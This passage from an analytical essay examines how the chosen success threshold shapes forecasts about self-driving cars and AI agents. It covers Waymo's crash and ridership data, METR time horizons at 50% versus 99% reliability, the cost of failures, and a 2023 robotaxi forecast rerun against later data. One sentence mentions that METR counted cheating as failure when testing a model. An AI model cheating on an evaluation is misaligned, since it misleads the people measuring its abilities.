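The local rate is the better match for Waymo's data, which are counts of vehicles in crashes. By that standard, the record would be good enough with zero or one fatal crash, but just short with two. The standard may be somewhat too generous, though, because slow streets have fewer deaths, and almost half of the Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo itself says it has not yet driven far enough to establish a difference in fatal crashes.

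The case that deaths have fallen is stronger if one accepts indirect evidence. A fall from 58 serious or fatal crashes to three is far too large to be due to chance, and it would be surprising if deaths had not fallen too. If they fell by the same 95%, Waymo should expect about 0.3 fatal crashes in its 271 million miles. But this estimate assumes that Waymo's remaining crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers, and three crashes are too few to establish that.

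All these calculations assume that the fleet's driving system stayed the same, but Waymo changed both its software and its hardware as the miles accumulated. At the current pace, it would have to run a single version unchanged for about 16 months to collect 275 million miles on it.

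## Choosing the level that counts as success

Waymo's record supports the claim that driverless cars have "proved safer than people" if the claim is about injuries, but not yet if it is about deaths. Forecasts about AI can be ambiguous too. A forecast that AI will soon do a month of programming work could mean that it will succeed half the time or 99 times in 100, and it may reach the second level years after the first.

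### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. To get from there to 99%, a forecaster needs a model of how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the work, measured in human time. If that failure rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

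p = e^(−λt)

Radioactive decay follows the same law, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. Ord thinks agents would behave like this if long tasks consist of many steps and failing any one of them fails the task. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 99% horizon is 0.01005/0.693, or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon.

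METR's logistic formula gives a different answer. Solving it for task length gives

t = h · 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β, about 0.6 on average, is the gain in log-odds each time the task gets half as long. A 99% success rate requires log-odds of 4.6. That takes 7.7 halvings, so the tasks have to be about 200 times shorter.

The Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out, lets the failure rate change during a task:

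p = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents. (It matches METR's β only by coincidence.)

The table shows how many times shorter than the 50% horizon each of the other horizons is.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic, β = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
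|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 7 | 13 | 23 |
| 99% | 69 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2,900 | 54,000 |

For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is therefore 14 minutes, 5 minutes or 50 seconds.

If horizons at every success rate have the same doubling time, these factors can also be converted into waiting times. A factor of 69 is 6.1 doublings, so under a constant failure rate the 99% horizon reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does. The next table converts this into years, using the two doubling times METR has found for software tasks and the 20-month doubling time it found for Tesla's driving system.

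| Model and success rate | Doublings after 50% | 4 months each | 7 months each | 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, 99% | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years | 10 years |
| Constant failure rate, 99.9% | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years | 16 years |
| Logistic, 99% | 7.7 | 2.6 years | 4.5 years | 13 years |
| Logistic, 99.9% | 11.5 | 3.8 years | 6.7 years | 19 years |
| Weibull, 99% | 10.2 | 3.4 years | 5.9 years | 17 years |
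| Weibull, 99.9% | 15.7 | 5.2 years | 9.2 years | 26 years |

The success threshold matters more when the trend is slower. Raising it from 50% to 99% delays the forecast date by two to six years for software, and by at least ten years for driving.

### Which curve the data support

METR's results suggest that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to them and found a shape parameter, k, below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to give up his earlier proposal of a constant rate. If the rate does fall, agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, so his first estimates of 99% horizons were probably too long. Hamilton's k for humans was lower still, at 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

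The Weibull and the logistic are about equally well supported by the evidence. Each curve fitted seven models better on the score Hamilton used, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared several curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting its results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and the Weibull did about as well as METR's usual logistic.

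None of this helps much with 99% horizons, because the curves hardly differ between 20% and 80% success but separate quickly above that range. Hamilton finds that the Weibull horizon is 100 times shorter than the logistic one at 99.9%, and Ord gives a factor of 20 at 99%. The gaps in the first table are smaller, probably because it uses one round value for each slope. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's set has 228.

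To allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks, METR tried a logistic curve that never rises above 99.5%, and it predicted the left-out results about as well as the usual curve. With β still at 0.6, the 99% horizon on this curve is about 450 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and there is no 99.9% horizon. A 99% horizon of 14 minutes or 5 minutes also falls within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small error in the success rate would move the estimate a long way.

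Even the falling failure rate may come from mixing tasks. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. The difficult tasks lower the success rate at fairly short lengths, and most of the successes at long lengths come from the easy tasks. The combined curve then flattens as if agents became more reliable the longer they worked. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that any logistic curve of METR's kind could arise this way if its β is at most 0.69, a range that includes METR's average.

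Repeated attempts at the same task can partly test whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes out of four made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. With constant failure rates, the horizon should be four times shorter, even if the rates differ between tasks. Zhao reaches a similar result for the five frontier models in METR's original data, though in the expanded data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The risk of failure may rise during a task, or human time may be only a loose guide to difficulty, but Zhao's method can't distinguish between these explanations.

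Differences between tasks also matter to buyers. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. A company whose work resembled that third would have had a reliable tool long before the average success rate reached 99%, though it would have needed many more runs than METR's to be sure the tool was reliable. According to Zhao, Moss (2026) found that allowing for such differences changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

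### The dispute over 50%

METR reports the 50% horizon mainly for practical reasons. It is the easiest level to estimate, whereas *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) suggests that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths. This matches the arithmetic RAND applied to road deaths, since an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks in a row. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

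METR also has some evidence that the choice of success rate doesn't affect the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. But the two figures are not independent, because they come from the same two-parameter curve. If a model gets better at tasks it completes a fifth of the time, the refitted curve can give it a shorter 80% horizon. And even if the horizons grow at the same rate for every success rate, they reach a given task length years apart. The 50% horizon is a reasonable measure of the speed of progress, but it doesn't show when a particular job is ready for automation.

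Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, objects to treating 50% as success. A reader commenting under his *Misplaced panic over AI progress* develops the objection, arguing that an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time is transformative for a developer who reviews the output and keeps only what works, but a disaster for a business that sends the output straight to customers. The reader estimates that such a business needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* also gives reliability as one reason why a one-hour horizon had not led to the automation of much shorter jobs.

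But a higher threshold may be above the human level. In a discussion of *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper*, the creator of a 99% chart warns that people may succeed on fewer than 90% or even 80% of some tasks. The professionals METR hired succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at its longer tasks, or 51%. METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so their true ability was higher. Even so, a 99% threshold is higher than METR has seen people achieve on these tasks.

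### How much reliability is worth having

The dispute is easier to resolve for a particular use, because the costs then determine the threshold. Suppose that each attempt costs c to run, a success is worth V, and a failure causes a loss of L. The average gain from an attempt is

pV − (1 − p)L − c

which is above zero when

p > (L + c)/(V + L)

The table gives the result for V = 100 and c = 10.

| Loss from a failure | Success rate needed | Failures allowed |
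|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| 20 | 25% | 3 in 4 |
| 80 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 91.8% | 1 in 12 |
| 10,000 | 99.1% | 1 in 112 |
| 100,000 | 99.91% | 1 in 1,112 |

METR's 50% success threshold is the break-even point when a failure loses nearly as much as a success gains. The highest failure rate a user can accept is (V − c)/(V + L), where V is the gain from a success, L is the loss from a failure and c is the cost of an attempt. Once L is much larger than V, making it ten times larger cuts the acceptable failure rate to about a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.1%.

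Drafting code is near the top of the table because a developer who spots a bad draft loses only a little time. Review can help even when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a failure would cost 10,000, but a review costing 20 catches 99% of failures, and discarding those failures costs nothing. The average loss from a failure drops to 100 and the cost of an attempt rises to 30, so the success rate needed falls from 99.1% to 65%. This benefit disappears if the reviewer can't spot the errors. METR expects that as AI needs less help, it will fail in more complex ways that take people longer to fix, so L may rise along with the success rate.

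Nobody can review a self-driving car's manoeuvres before it makes them, so a person has to supervise it continuously. That takes up a driver's full time, which is most of what automation was meant to save. Without supervision, a failure can injure someone. If a ride earns $20 and costs $12 to run, and an injury crash costs the operator $200,000, the operator breaks even at one crash in 25,000 rides, or a success rate of 99.996%.

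Even that may not be safe enough for the public. At five miles a ride, 25,000 rides come to 125,000 miles, and the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. An operator with these costs could make money from a car about twice as dangerous as a human driver. The formula includes only the losses the operator has to pay for, which is one reason for regulators to set their own threshold.

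It also compares using AI with leaving the job undone. If a person would otherwise do the job, AI has to beat that person's average gain. Suppose the person succeeds 99.9% of the time at a cost of 60. If a failure loses 20, the success rate AI needs rises from 25% to 58%. If a failure loses 10,000, it rises from 99.1% to 99.4%. An AI system that costs much less to run can therefore be worth using even if it is less reliable than a person, but the more a failure costs, the closer its reliability has to be to the person's.

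### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described the long gap between impressive demonstrations and finished products as a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% the second and 99.9% the third, and he said each nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy had a nearly perfect ride in an early Waymo around 2014 and thought the technology was very close to ready. He expects the same pattern in software where mistakes can expose people's private data, but not in casual programming.

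On all three curves in the first table, each added nine of reliability takes a roughly fixed number of doublings of the horizon: about 3.3 under a constant failure rate, slightly under four on METR's logistic curve, and 5.5 on the Weibull curve. If horizons double on a steady schedule, each nine also takes a roughly fixed time. Ord calculates about two years per nine, assuming a constant failure rate and seven months per doubling. These predictions follow from the formulas, though, and nobody has measured AI agents at 99.9% reliability to check them.

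Successive nines of reliability can also take equal time but unequal amounts of work. With a constant failure rate and a four-month doubling time, each nine would take 13 months, during which developers would raise training compute about fivefold at the usual rate of growth.

For driving, the best evidence on effort points against Karpathy's claim. In the software reliability model that best matched Waymo's early disengagements, the distance between failures rises in proportion to the total miles driven. Going from one failure every 1,000 miles to one every 10,000 therefore takes about ten times as many total test miles, and the next nine multiplies that total by ten again. A company can still add nines at a steady pace if its mileage grows fast enough. This evidence is limited, because disengagements are a poor measure of reliability and test miles are only one kind of work.

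The timing doesn't look regular either. Karpathy guessed that Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there, which implies a doubling time of six to nine months. At the 20-month doubling time that METR found, a single nine takes five and a half years. In Roth's figures from the same volunteer tracker, Tesla gained only 1.2 nines between version 10 and June 2026, and more than four fifths of that gain came after the last version 12 build he lists.

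Karpathy's idea is more useful for estimating how far there is to go. Moving from 1,950 miles per critical disengagement to the human benchmark of 265,000 miles per injury crash takes 2.1 more nines if every critical disengagement would have ended in an injury without the driver. If only one in ten would have, it takes 1.1. At one doubling a year, the first case would take about seven years and the second just under four. Nobody knows the true share, so uncertainty about what counts as a failure changes the forecast by more than three years, even if the growth rate is fixed.

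### The same question in different words

Definitions can have an even larger effect. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using two descriptions of human-level AI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of AI that can do any task a human can do, and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later, of AI that can do any human occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Perhaps respondents read "occupation" as a whole job, with its responsibilities and customers, and "task" as something closer to a test.

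Some newer forecasts define success more exactly. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks about "weakly general" AI, which must pass a fixed set of tests, including a Turing test and an old video game. It also asks about the first "general" AI system, which must pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a more demanding standard, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

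| Threshold | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First "general" AI system | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Better than 90% of professionals | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Better than 90% of professionals | Experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Any human task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Any human occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

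The cleanest comparison is between the two Metaculus dates, which come from the same site in the same month and are four years apart. The gap between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute is much larger, but part of it comes from asking different people. The institute's dates, including its 2050 median, also assume that most of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. A headline that gives "2028" or "2050" as the date for general AI omits most of what a reader needs to compare them.

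### Fixing the threshold in advance

A forecaster can prevent many of these disputes by writing down, before the results arrive:

- which tasks or trips count, on which version of the metric, and at what success rate
- how much human help the system may have and how much it may spend
- how many trials are enough
- who decides, from which data, and what happens if the data stop.

Forecasters can easily overlook the risk that a measure will be discontinued. Anyone who had used California's disengagement figures to state a forecast about self-driving cars could no longer check it once the state dropped the measure. A public count, such as a million driverless rides a day, is easier to check, although it depends on demand and investment as well as on how well the cars drive.

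The reason for choosing a success level shouldn't depend on how well current systems perform. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work partly because new employees begin to produce value after about that long, so AI with this horizon might be able to acquire the background knowledge a job requires. This reason is debatable, but it would apply equally if models were improving half as fast. For individual tasks, they based the passing score on human performance. Much longer horizons are harder to define. METR points out that a three-year horizon could mean working for three years with normal feedback from a manager or with none at all. Its tasks involve no interaction with people, so they don't determine which meaning applies.

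Forecasting several thresholds at once also helps. If a forecaster gives separate dates for 50%, 80% and 99%, they can't later claim that the easiest threshold was the one that mattered, and a critic can't claim that it was the hardest.

Sometimes a threshold or metric has to change. The modelling problem that METR found in March 2026 was an unintended penalty on steep curves, which had made strong models' 50% horizons too long and most 80% horizons too short. METR removed the penalty for every model, explained the effect and recorded the change in a dated log. This was a correction because the method was wrong, and METR would have had the same reason to fix it if the horizons had gone up.

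Changing the success threshold is an evasion if the only reason is that the result was unwelcome. If a sceptic accepts a 50% horizon of one month as the test, then asks for 99% once a model passes it, the original forecast was wrong and the 99% standard makes a new one. The same goes for a company that promises driverless cars and then counts cars with a driver supervising. Either may have good reasons for the new standard, since 99% is the better threshold for some work. They should still score the original forecast as it was written, and apply the new standard to earlier systems as well as the latest one.

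Rules set in advance can also settle awkward cases. METR already counted cheating as failure when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. If METR had chosen that rule after seeing how much the horizon depended on it, readers would have had good reason to doubt whichever figure it published.

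## Projections of driverless travel compared with what happened

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, took part in an online discussion about whether robotaxis would arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI). He set the success threshold for robotaxis at a million fairly normal taxi rides a day, with no human watching and ready to take over. One of the dates he gave for reaching it was 2025, so the forecasts can now be compared with the outcome.

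### The 2023 exchange

Kokotajlo suspected that robotaxis might be harder to build than AGI. He roughly estimated that a neural network ten times as large would add tens of thousands of dollars to a Tesla's price and cut its range by 6%, whereas AI developers could enlarge a language model by buying more chips. He also thought a robotaxi company could survive only one or two deaths, while a chatbot can make many mistakes without much harm.

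He believed there were about 500 self-driving cars and that the number was growing slowly, but said he would change his mind if it was growing tenfold a year, or even doubling. Others showed him figures for Cruise, whose cars' cumulative mileage was rising about tenfold a year. One commenter extended the trend and got nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so driverless cars would be almost everywhere by that date. The commenter called the projection wildly speculative and thought Cruise's growth would probably slow first. Kokotajlo moved his own date for a million rides a day to 2025.

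That date is consistent with the commenter's curve. If total miles grow tenfold a year and reach a trillion at the end of 2027, they pass 1 billion at the end of 2024. At that point the total is growing at a rate of 2.3 billion miles a year (ln 10 times its current level). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data in which Waymo's cars drive about eight miles for each ride, including the miles without a passenger. At that ratio, a million rides a day would take about 3 billion miles a year, a rate the curve reaches in February 2025.

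By 2027 the curve is much less plausible, because Cruise would have had to drive 900 billion miles in that year alone. Waymo's cars now average around 70,000 miles a year, according to figures from FutureSearch, a forecasting site. At that rate, Cruise would have needed about 13 million cars, and in 2023 it had about 400.

Kokotajlo soon changed his mind again. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 support workers for every car, and that the workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. He wrote that if this was accurate, his original view had been right, because cars that needed so much help didn't qualify as robotaxis.

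Other participants thought robotaxis had already arrived, since Waymo was carrying passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. One of them argued that further growth depended mostly on regulation. Kokotajlo replied that one could just as well say AGI had arrived with GPT-4. They disagreed about the threshold for arrival, so better data on Cruise's growth could not have settled the question.

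Asked why he chose a million rides, Kokotajlo said he hadn't picked the number very carefully. To him it meant that robotaxis had become a normal, profitable business with no hidden catch. The number measures that only loosely, because a company could give a million rides a day at a loss or make money on far fewer. The date also depends heavily on the unit of time. Kokotajlo's date would have been correct for a monthly threshold, since Waymo passed a million rides a month in the spring of 2025.

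Kokotajlo and the commenter also disagreed about the metric. The commenter used cumulative miles, while Kokotajlo's threshold was in daily rides, and the news that changed Kokotajlo's mind back was about remote help. His definition allows some remote help, since a worker who responds to a request for help isn't necessarily watching the car. However, a company with more support workers than cars is unlikely to be the profitable business he had in mind. Waymo's service now looks very different from Cruise's in how much remote help it needs. Hubbard reports 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles in California, or about one every 200 miles, although the two companies' figures may not count the same kinds of help.

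### Cruise's end and Waymo's growth

The commenter was right that Cruise's growth might not last, but it ended suddenly, and no one could have predicted when from the mileage curve. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi business.

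Waymo, meanwhile, kept growing. It announced more than 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (CleanTechnica, 2024) and over 150,000 that December (Waymo, 2024). Quartz reported 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* put the figure above 400,000 in February 2026, and Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that it reached 500,000 in late March.

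Waymo said in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) that it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, repeated the target in February 2026 and called the moment "an inflection point", as Claims Journal (2026) reported. She meant that growth was taking off, not that it had reached the inflection point of an S-curve. Waymo was at 500,000 rides a week in March, so it needed to double that in nine months, whereas the previous doubling had taken 11 months.

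The stated figure has hardly changed since. According to FutureSearch, Alphabet gave no weekly number on its earnings calls in July and October. It also notes that a Waymo spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million" on 17 November. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) gave the same figure on 3 December. FutureSearch considers a million by the end of the year very unlikely. Its median forecast for the next figure Alphabet reports is 650,000, with a 10% chance of more than 880,000.

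Waymo's ridership may have grown even though its announced figure didn't, because companies tend to publish round numbers and "over half a million" has no upper limit. State data suggest some growth. California's weekly rides reached a spring peak of about 330,000 in April, so if Waymo gave 500,000 nationwide in March, at least 170,000 were probably in other states. California had about 357,000 in September, which would put the national total at 527,000 or more if rides elsewhere hadn't fallen. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000 for November, based mainly on growth in miles and vehicles.

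### Miles, cars, cities and rides

Waymo's growth in 2026 looks different by other measures. The fleet and national mileage figures in the table come from FutureSearch. For cities, Levin counted 10 markets in March, and Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 in November. The California figures come, directly or by simple arithmetic, from Hubbard's report on data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides there.

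| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated paid rides a week | 500,000 (March) | Over 500,000 (November) | Not stated |
| Driverless miles a week | 3.9 million (second quarter) | 6 million (November) | About +50% |
| Fleet | 3,871 (June) | 4,488 (November) | +16% |
| Metropolitan areas | 10 (March) | 15 (November) | +50% |
| California, all miles | 28 million (second quarter) | 33.3 million (third quarter) | +18% |
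| California, miles with a rider | 16.5 million (second quarter) | 17.3 million (third quarter) | +5% |
| California, rides | 4.2 million (second quarter) | 4.08 million (third quarter) | −3% |

The last three rows cover the same cars over the same two quarters. Total mileage rose by 18% while rides fell slightly, partly because the average ride got longer but mostly because the cars drove more miles without passengers. The share of miles driven without passengers rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests three possible explanations, which the data can't distinguish: the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or it may have positioned them less efficiently after a pause in freeway service.

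Rides are the right metric for Kokotajlo's threshold. The 50% rise in national mileage is useful evidence that the service is expanding, but it could greatly overstate the growth in rides if empty driving has risen elsewhere too. The number of cities is even weaker evidence, since a city on its first day of service counts as much as Los Angeles.

Quarterly totals can also hide changes within the quarter. California averaged about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, and then set a monthly record in September. Someone looking at data up to August would have seen a decline. September's rides were 50% above a year earlier, though only 8% above April's weekly peak.

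### Rerunning the forecast

The threshold of a million rides a day is 7 million a week, or 14 times the 500,000 a week that Waymo announced in March 2026. Reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. Weekly rides grew tenfold in the 22.5 months from May 2024 to March 2026, doubling every 6.8 months on average. At that pace, Waymo would reach the threshold in May 2028. But growth was much slower in the second half of that period. Rides took 11 months to double from April 2025 to March 2026, and at that pace Waymo would reach the threshold in late 2029.

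The next table adds other ways to extend Waymo's record.

| Data | Assumed growth | A million rides a day |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rides, May 2024 to March 2026 | Doubling every 6.8 months | Spring 2028 |
| Paid rides, April 2025 to March 2026 | Doubling every 11 months | Late 2029 |
| California rides, September 2025 to September 2026 | Doubling every 20.5 months | Early 2033 |
| Fleet, June to November 2026 | Doubling every 23 months | Late 2033 |
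| Paid rides, April 2025 to March 2026 | Straight line, 250,000 more every 11 months | About 2050 |
| Stated paid rides, March to November 2026 | None | No date |

The California row applies the state's growth rate to the whole country, which is probably too pessimistic because Waymo is adding cities elsewhere. The fleet row assumes that each car keeps giving about 129 rides a week, which is March's weekly rides divided by June's fleet. At that rate, a million rides a day would take about 54,000 cars, 12 times as many as Waymo has. New models could speed up fleet growth, so five months of data are a poor guide to the next seven years.

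The last row depends on the wording of the announcements. If the true figure in November was 550,000, rides had grown by 10% since March, and at that growth rate they would reach a million a day in 2044. If it was 700,000, they would get there in 2031. FutureSearch considers both figures plausible.

The older figures allow an out-of-sample test. A forecaster in April 2025 would have seen rides grow fivefold in under a year, from 50,000 to 250,000 a week, doubling every five months. Extending that pace gives almost 1.2 million rides a week in March 2026, more than twice the actual number, and a million a day in April 2027. In March 2026, the same method applied to the latest doubling gave late 2029 for a million rides a day, about two and a half years later than the forecast from eleven months before.

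This record fits a slowing exponential better than a steady one, but it doesn't show where growth will stop. Waymo's weekly rides rose by about 17,000 a month between May 2024 and April 2025, and by about 23,000 a month over the next 11 months. Monthly gains increased while percentage growth fell, as happens before the inflection point of an S-curve. The announcements since March are too vague to show whether gains have begun to shrink.

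All these dates refer to Waymo alone. Kokotajlo's definition includes rides from every operator in every country, so counting Chinese services and Waymo's American rivals could make the dates earlier. But rides in 2025 still fell far short of the threshold. Even in early 2026, Waymo was giving about 57,000 rides a day, a seventeenth of the threshold.

### Two windows on Waymo's mileage

In *Autonomous vehicle timeline*, Robin Stewart set a far higher threshold, asking when cars that don't need an attentive driver would account for nearly all driving in the United States. Stewart estimated that Waymo's cars drove about 27 million miles in 2024. If that was a quarter of all autonomous driving in the country, about one in every 30,000 miles driven there was autonomous.

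Stewart then extended two growth rates. Waymo's mileage had roughly tripled each year from 2014 to 2019, and at that rate autonomous driving would approach ubiquity around 2034. Growth averaged 75% a year from 2014 to 2024, which would move the date to around 2044.

The faster rate, 3-fold a year, seems too high for the figures behind it. Mileage rose 80-fold, from 100,000 in 2014 to about 8 million in 2019, which is about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, ubiquity comes around 2036. Using only the later years would have changed the date much more, to around 2066, because mileage grew by about 27% a year between 2019 and 2024, from 8 million to 27 million.

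Growth then sped up again. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week, a rate of about 200 million a year. If Stewart's figure for 2024 is right, the annual rate has roughly tripled each year since. A forecaster who took the five slow years as the start of a plateau would have been badly wrong so far. The comparison is rough, because most of the early miles were tests with a backup driver, while the recent ones are driverless.

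The ceiling is fairly easy to estimate here, since Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, though cheap robotaxis might raise it by leading people to travel more. If growth is logistic and starts at Stewart's rates, the share of autonomous driving reaches 50% when the exponential would have reached 100%. Going from 50% to 90% takes another two years at the faster rate and about four at the slower one. Replacing the exponential with a logistic curve therefore changes the forecast much less than switching between the two growth rates does. A different S-curve could make the last part take longer, for instance if rural drivers are slow to give up their cars.

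### Cumulative totals

Stewart used miles driven per year, whereas the 2023 commenter used the total since Cruise began. As long as growth is exponential, both series eventually grow at the same percentage rate. The rates diverge when growth slows, because a cumulative total keeps rising even if miles driven per year stop growing.

Suppose that a total C grows exponentially at rate r, so the company is driving rC miles a year. If its mileage then stays constant, the total after t more years is

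C(1 + rt)

For tenfold growth, r is 2.3, so in the year after the company stopped expanding, its total would still rise 3.3-fold. That is much slower than tenfold, but it would look impressive to anyone who didn't know the earlier rate. If the company took every car off the road, as Cruise did, the total would stay the same.

Waymo's cumulative ride total can also grow quickly while weekly rides stay flat. Waymo had given just over 5 million rides by the end of 2024 and about 20 million a year later. If it gave 500,000 rides a week throughout 2026, the total would more than double to 46 million by the end of the year. At the same rate, it would rise by another 57% in 2027 and 36% in 2028.

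Published totals can also be months old. In May 2026 the Miami Herald reported that Waymo had driven 170 million driverless miles, but Waymo's safety data showed 271 million by the end of June. Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter, so the Herald's figure must have been well out of date. Plotting both totals by publication date would show a sudden acceleration that did not happen.

Cumulative miles suit some purposes, such as deciding whether there is enough evidence to compare death rates, but forecasts of daily rides should use daily or weekly ride counts. If only cumulative totals are available, subtracting each total from the next gives the figure for the period between them, though errors in the dates can distort it.

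### Permits, vehicles and driving ability

Daily rides equal the number of cars in service multiplied by the average number of rides each one gives per day. Better driving can increase both, but so can new permits, faster car production and lower fares. A plateau in rides is therefore weak evidence that driving ability has stopped improving, and growth is equally weak evidence that it is improving, since a company can put the same software in more cars and cities.

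Waymo's expansion in California during 2026 shows how a delayed permit can hold back growth. In July, Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported that a delayed state decision was keeping the company out of parts of Northern and Southern California. The delay also prevented Waymo from charging for rides in its new vehicle, so those passenger trips didn't count as paid rides. The state commission approved the expansion in mid-August. Waymo's next filing covered 18 counties instead of five, although service in the new areas was due to start gradually. The approval let Waymo operate in more places without any change in how well its cars drove.

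Waymo's freeway service is a harder case because a regulator imposed the limit in response to poor driving. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and resumed them at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five markets that had them. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no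 injuries or collisions.

The commenter who had expected regulation to set the pace was therefore partly right. Regulators stopped Cruise's service and restricted Waymo's, but both times in response to how the cars drove. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. This recurrence is evidence of a weakness in Waymo's software as of November 2026, but not of a ceiling, because a later version may handle construction zones well.

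The effect on rides is uncertain. Service continues on surface streets, but Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, expects the loss of freeways to hurt airport trips most, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). California's weekly rides fell by about 13% between April and the July–August average, a period that included most of the first freeway pause, and rose by 24% in September as freeway access returned. The season or other factors may have caused some of that swing. If the second pause has a similar effect, rides could fall for several months and then recover quickly. A curve fitted to the months of the pause would then put the plateau far too low.

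A forecaster can't predict the date of that recovery from the ride data, because it depends on when Waymo convinces the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The reported conditions don't include a number of incident-free miles that would be enough.
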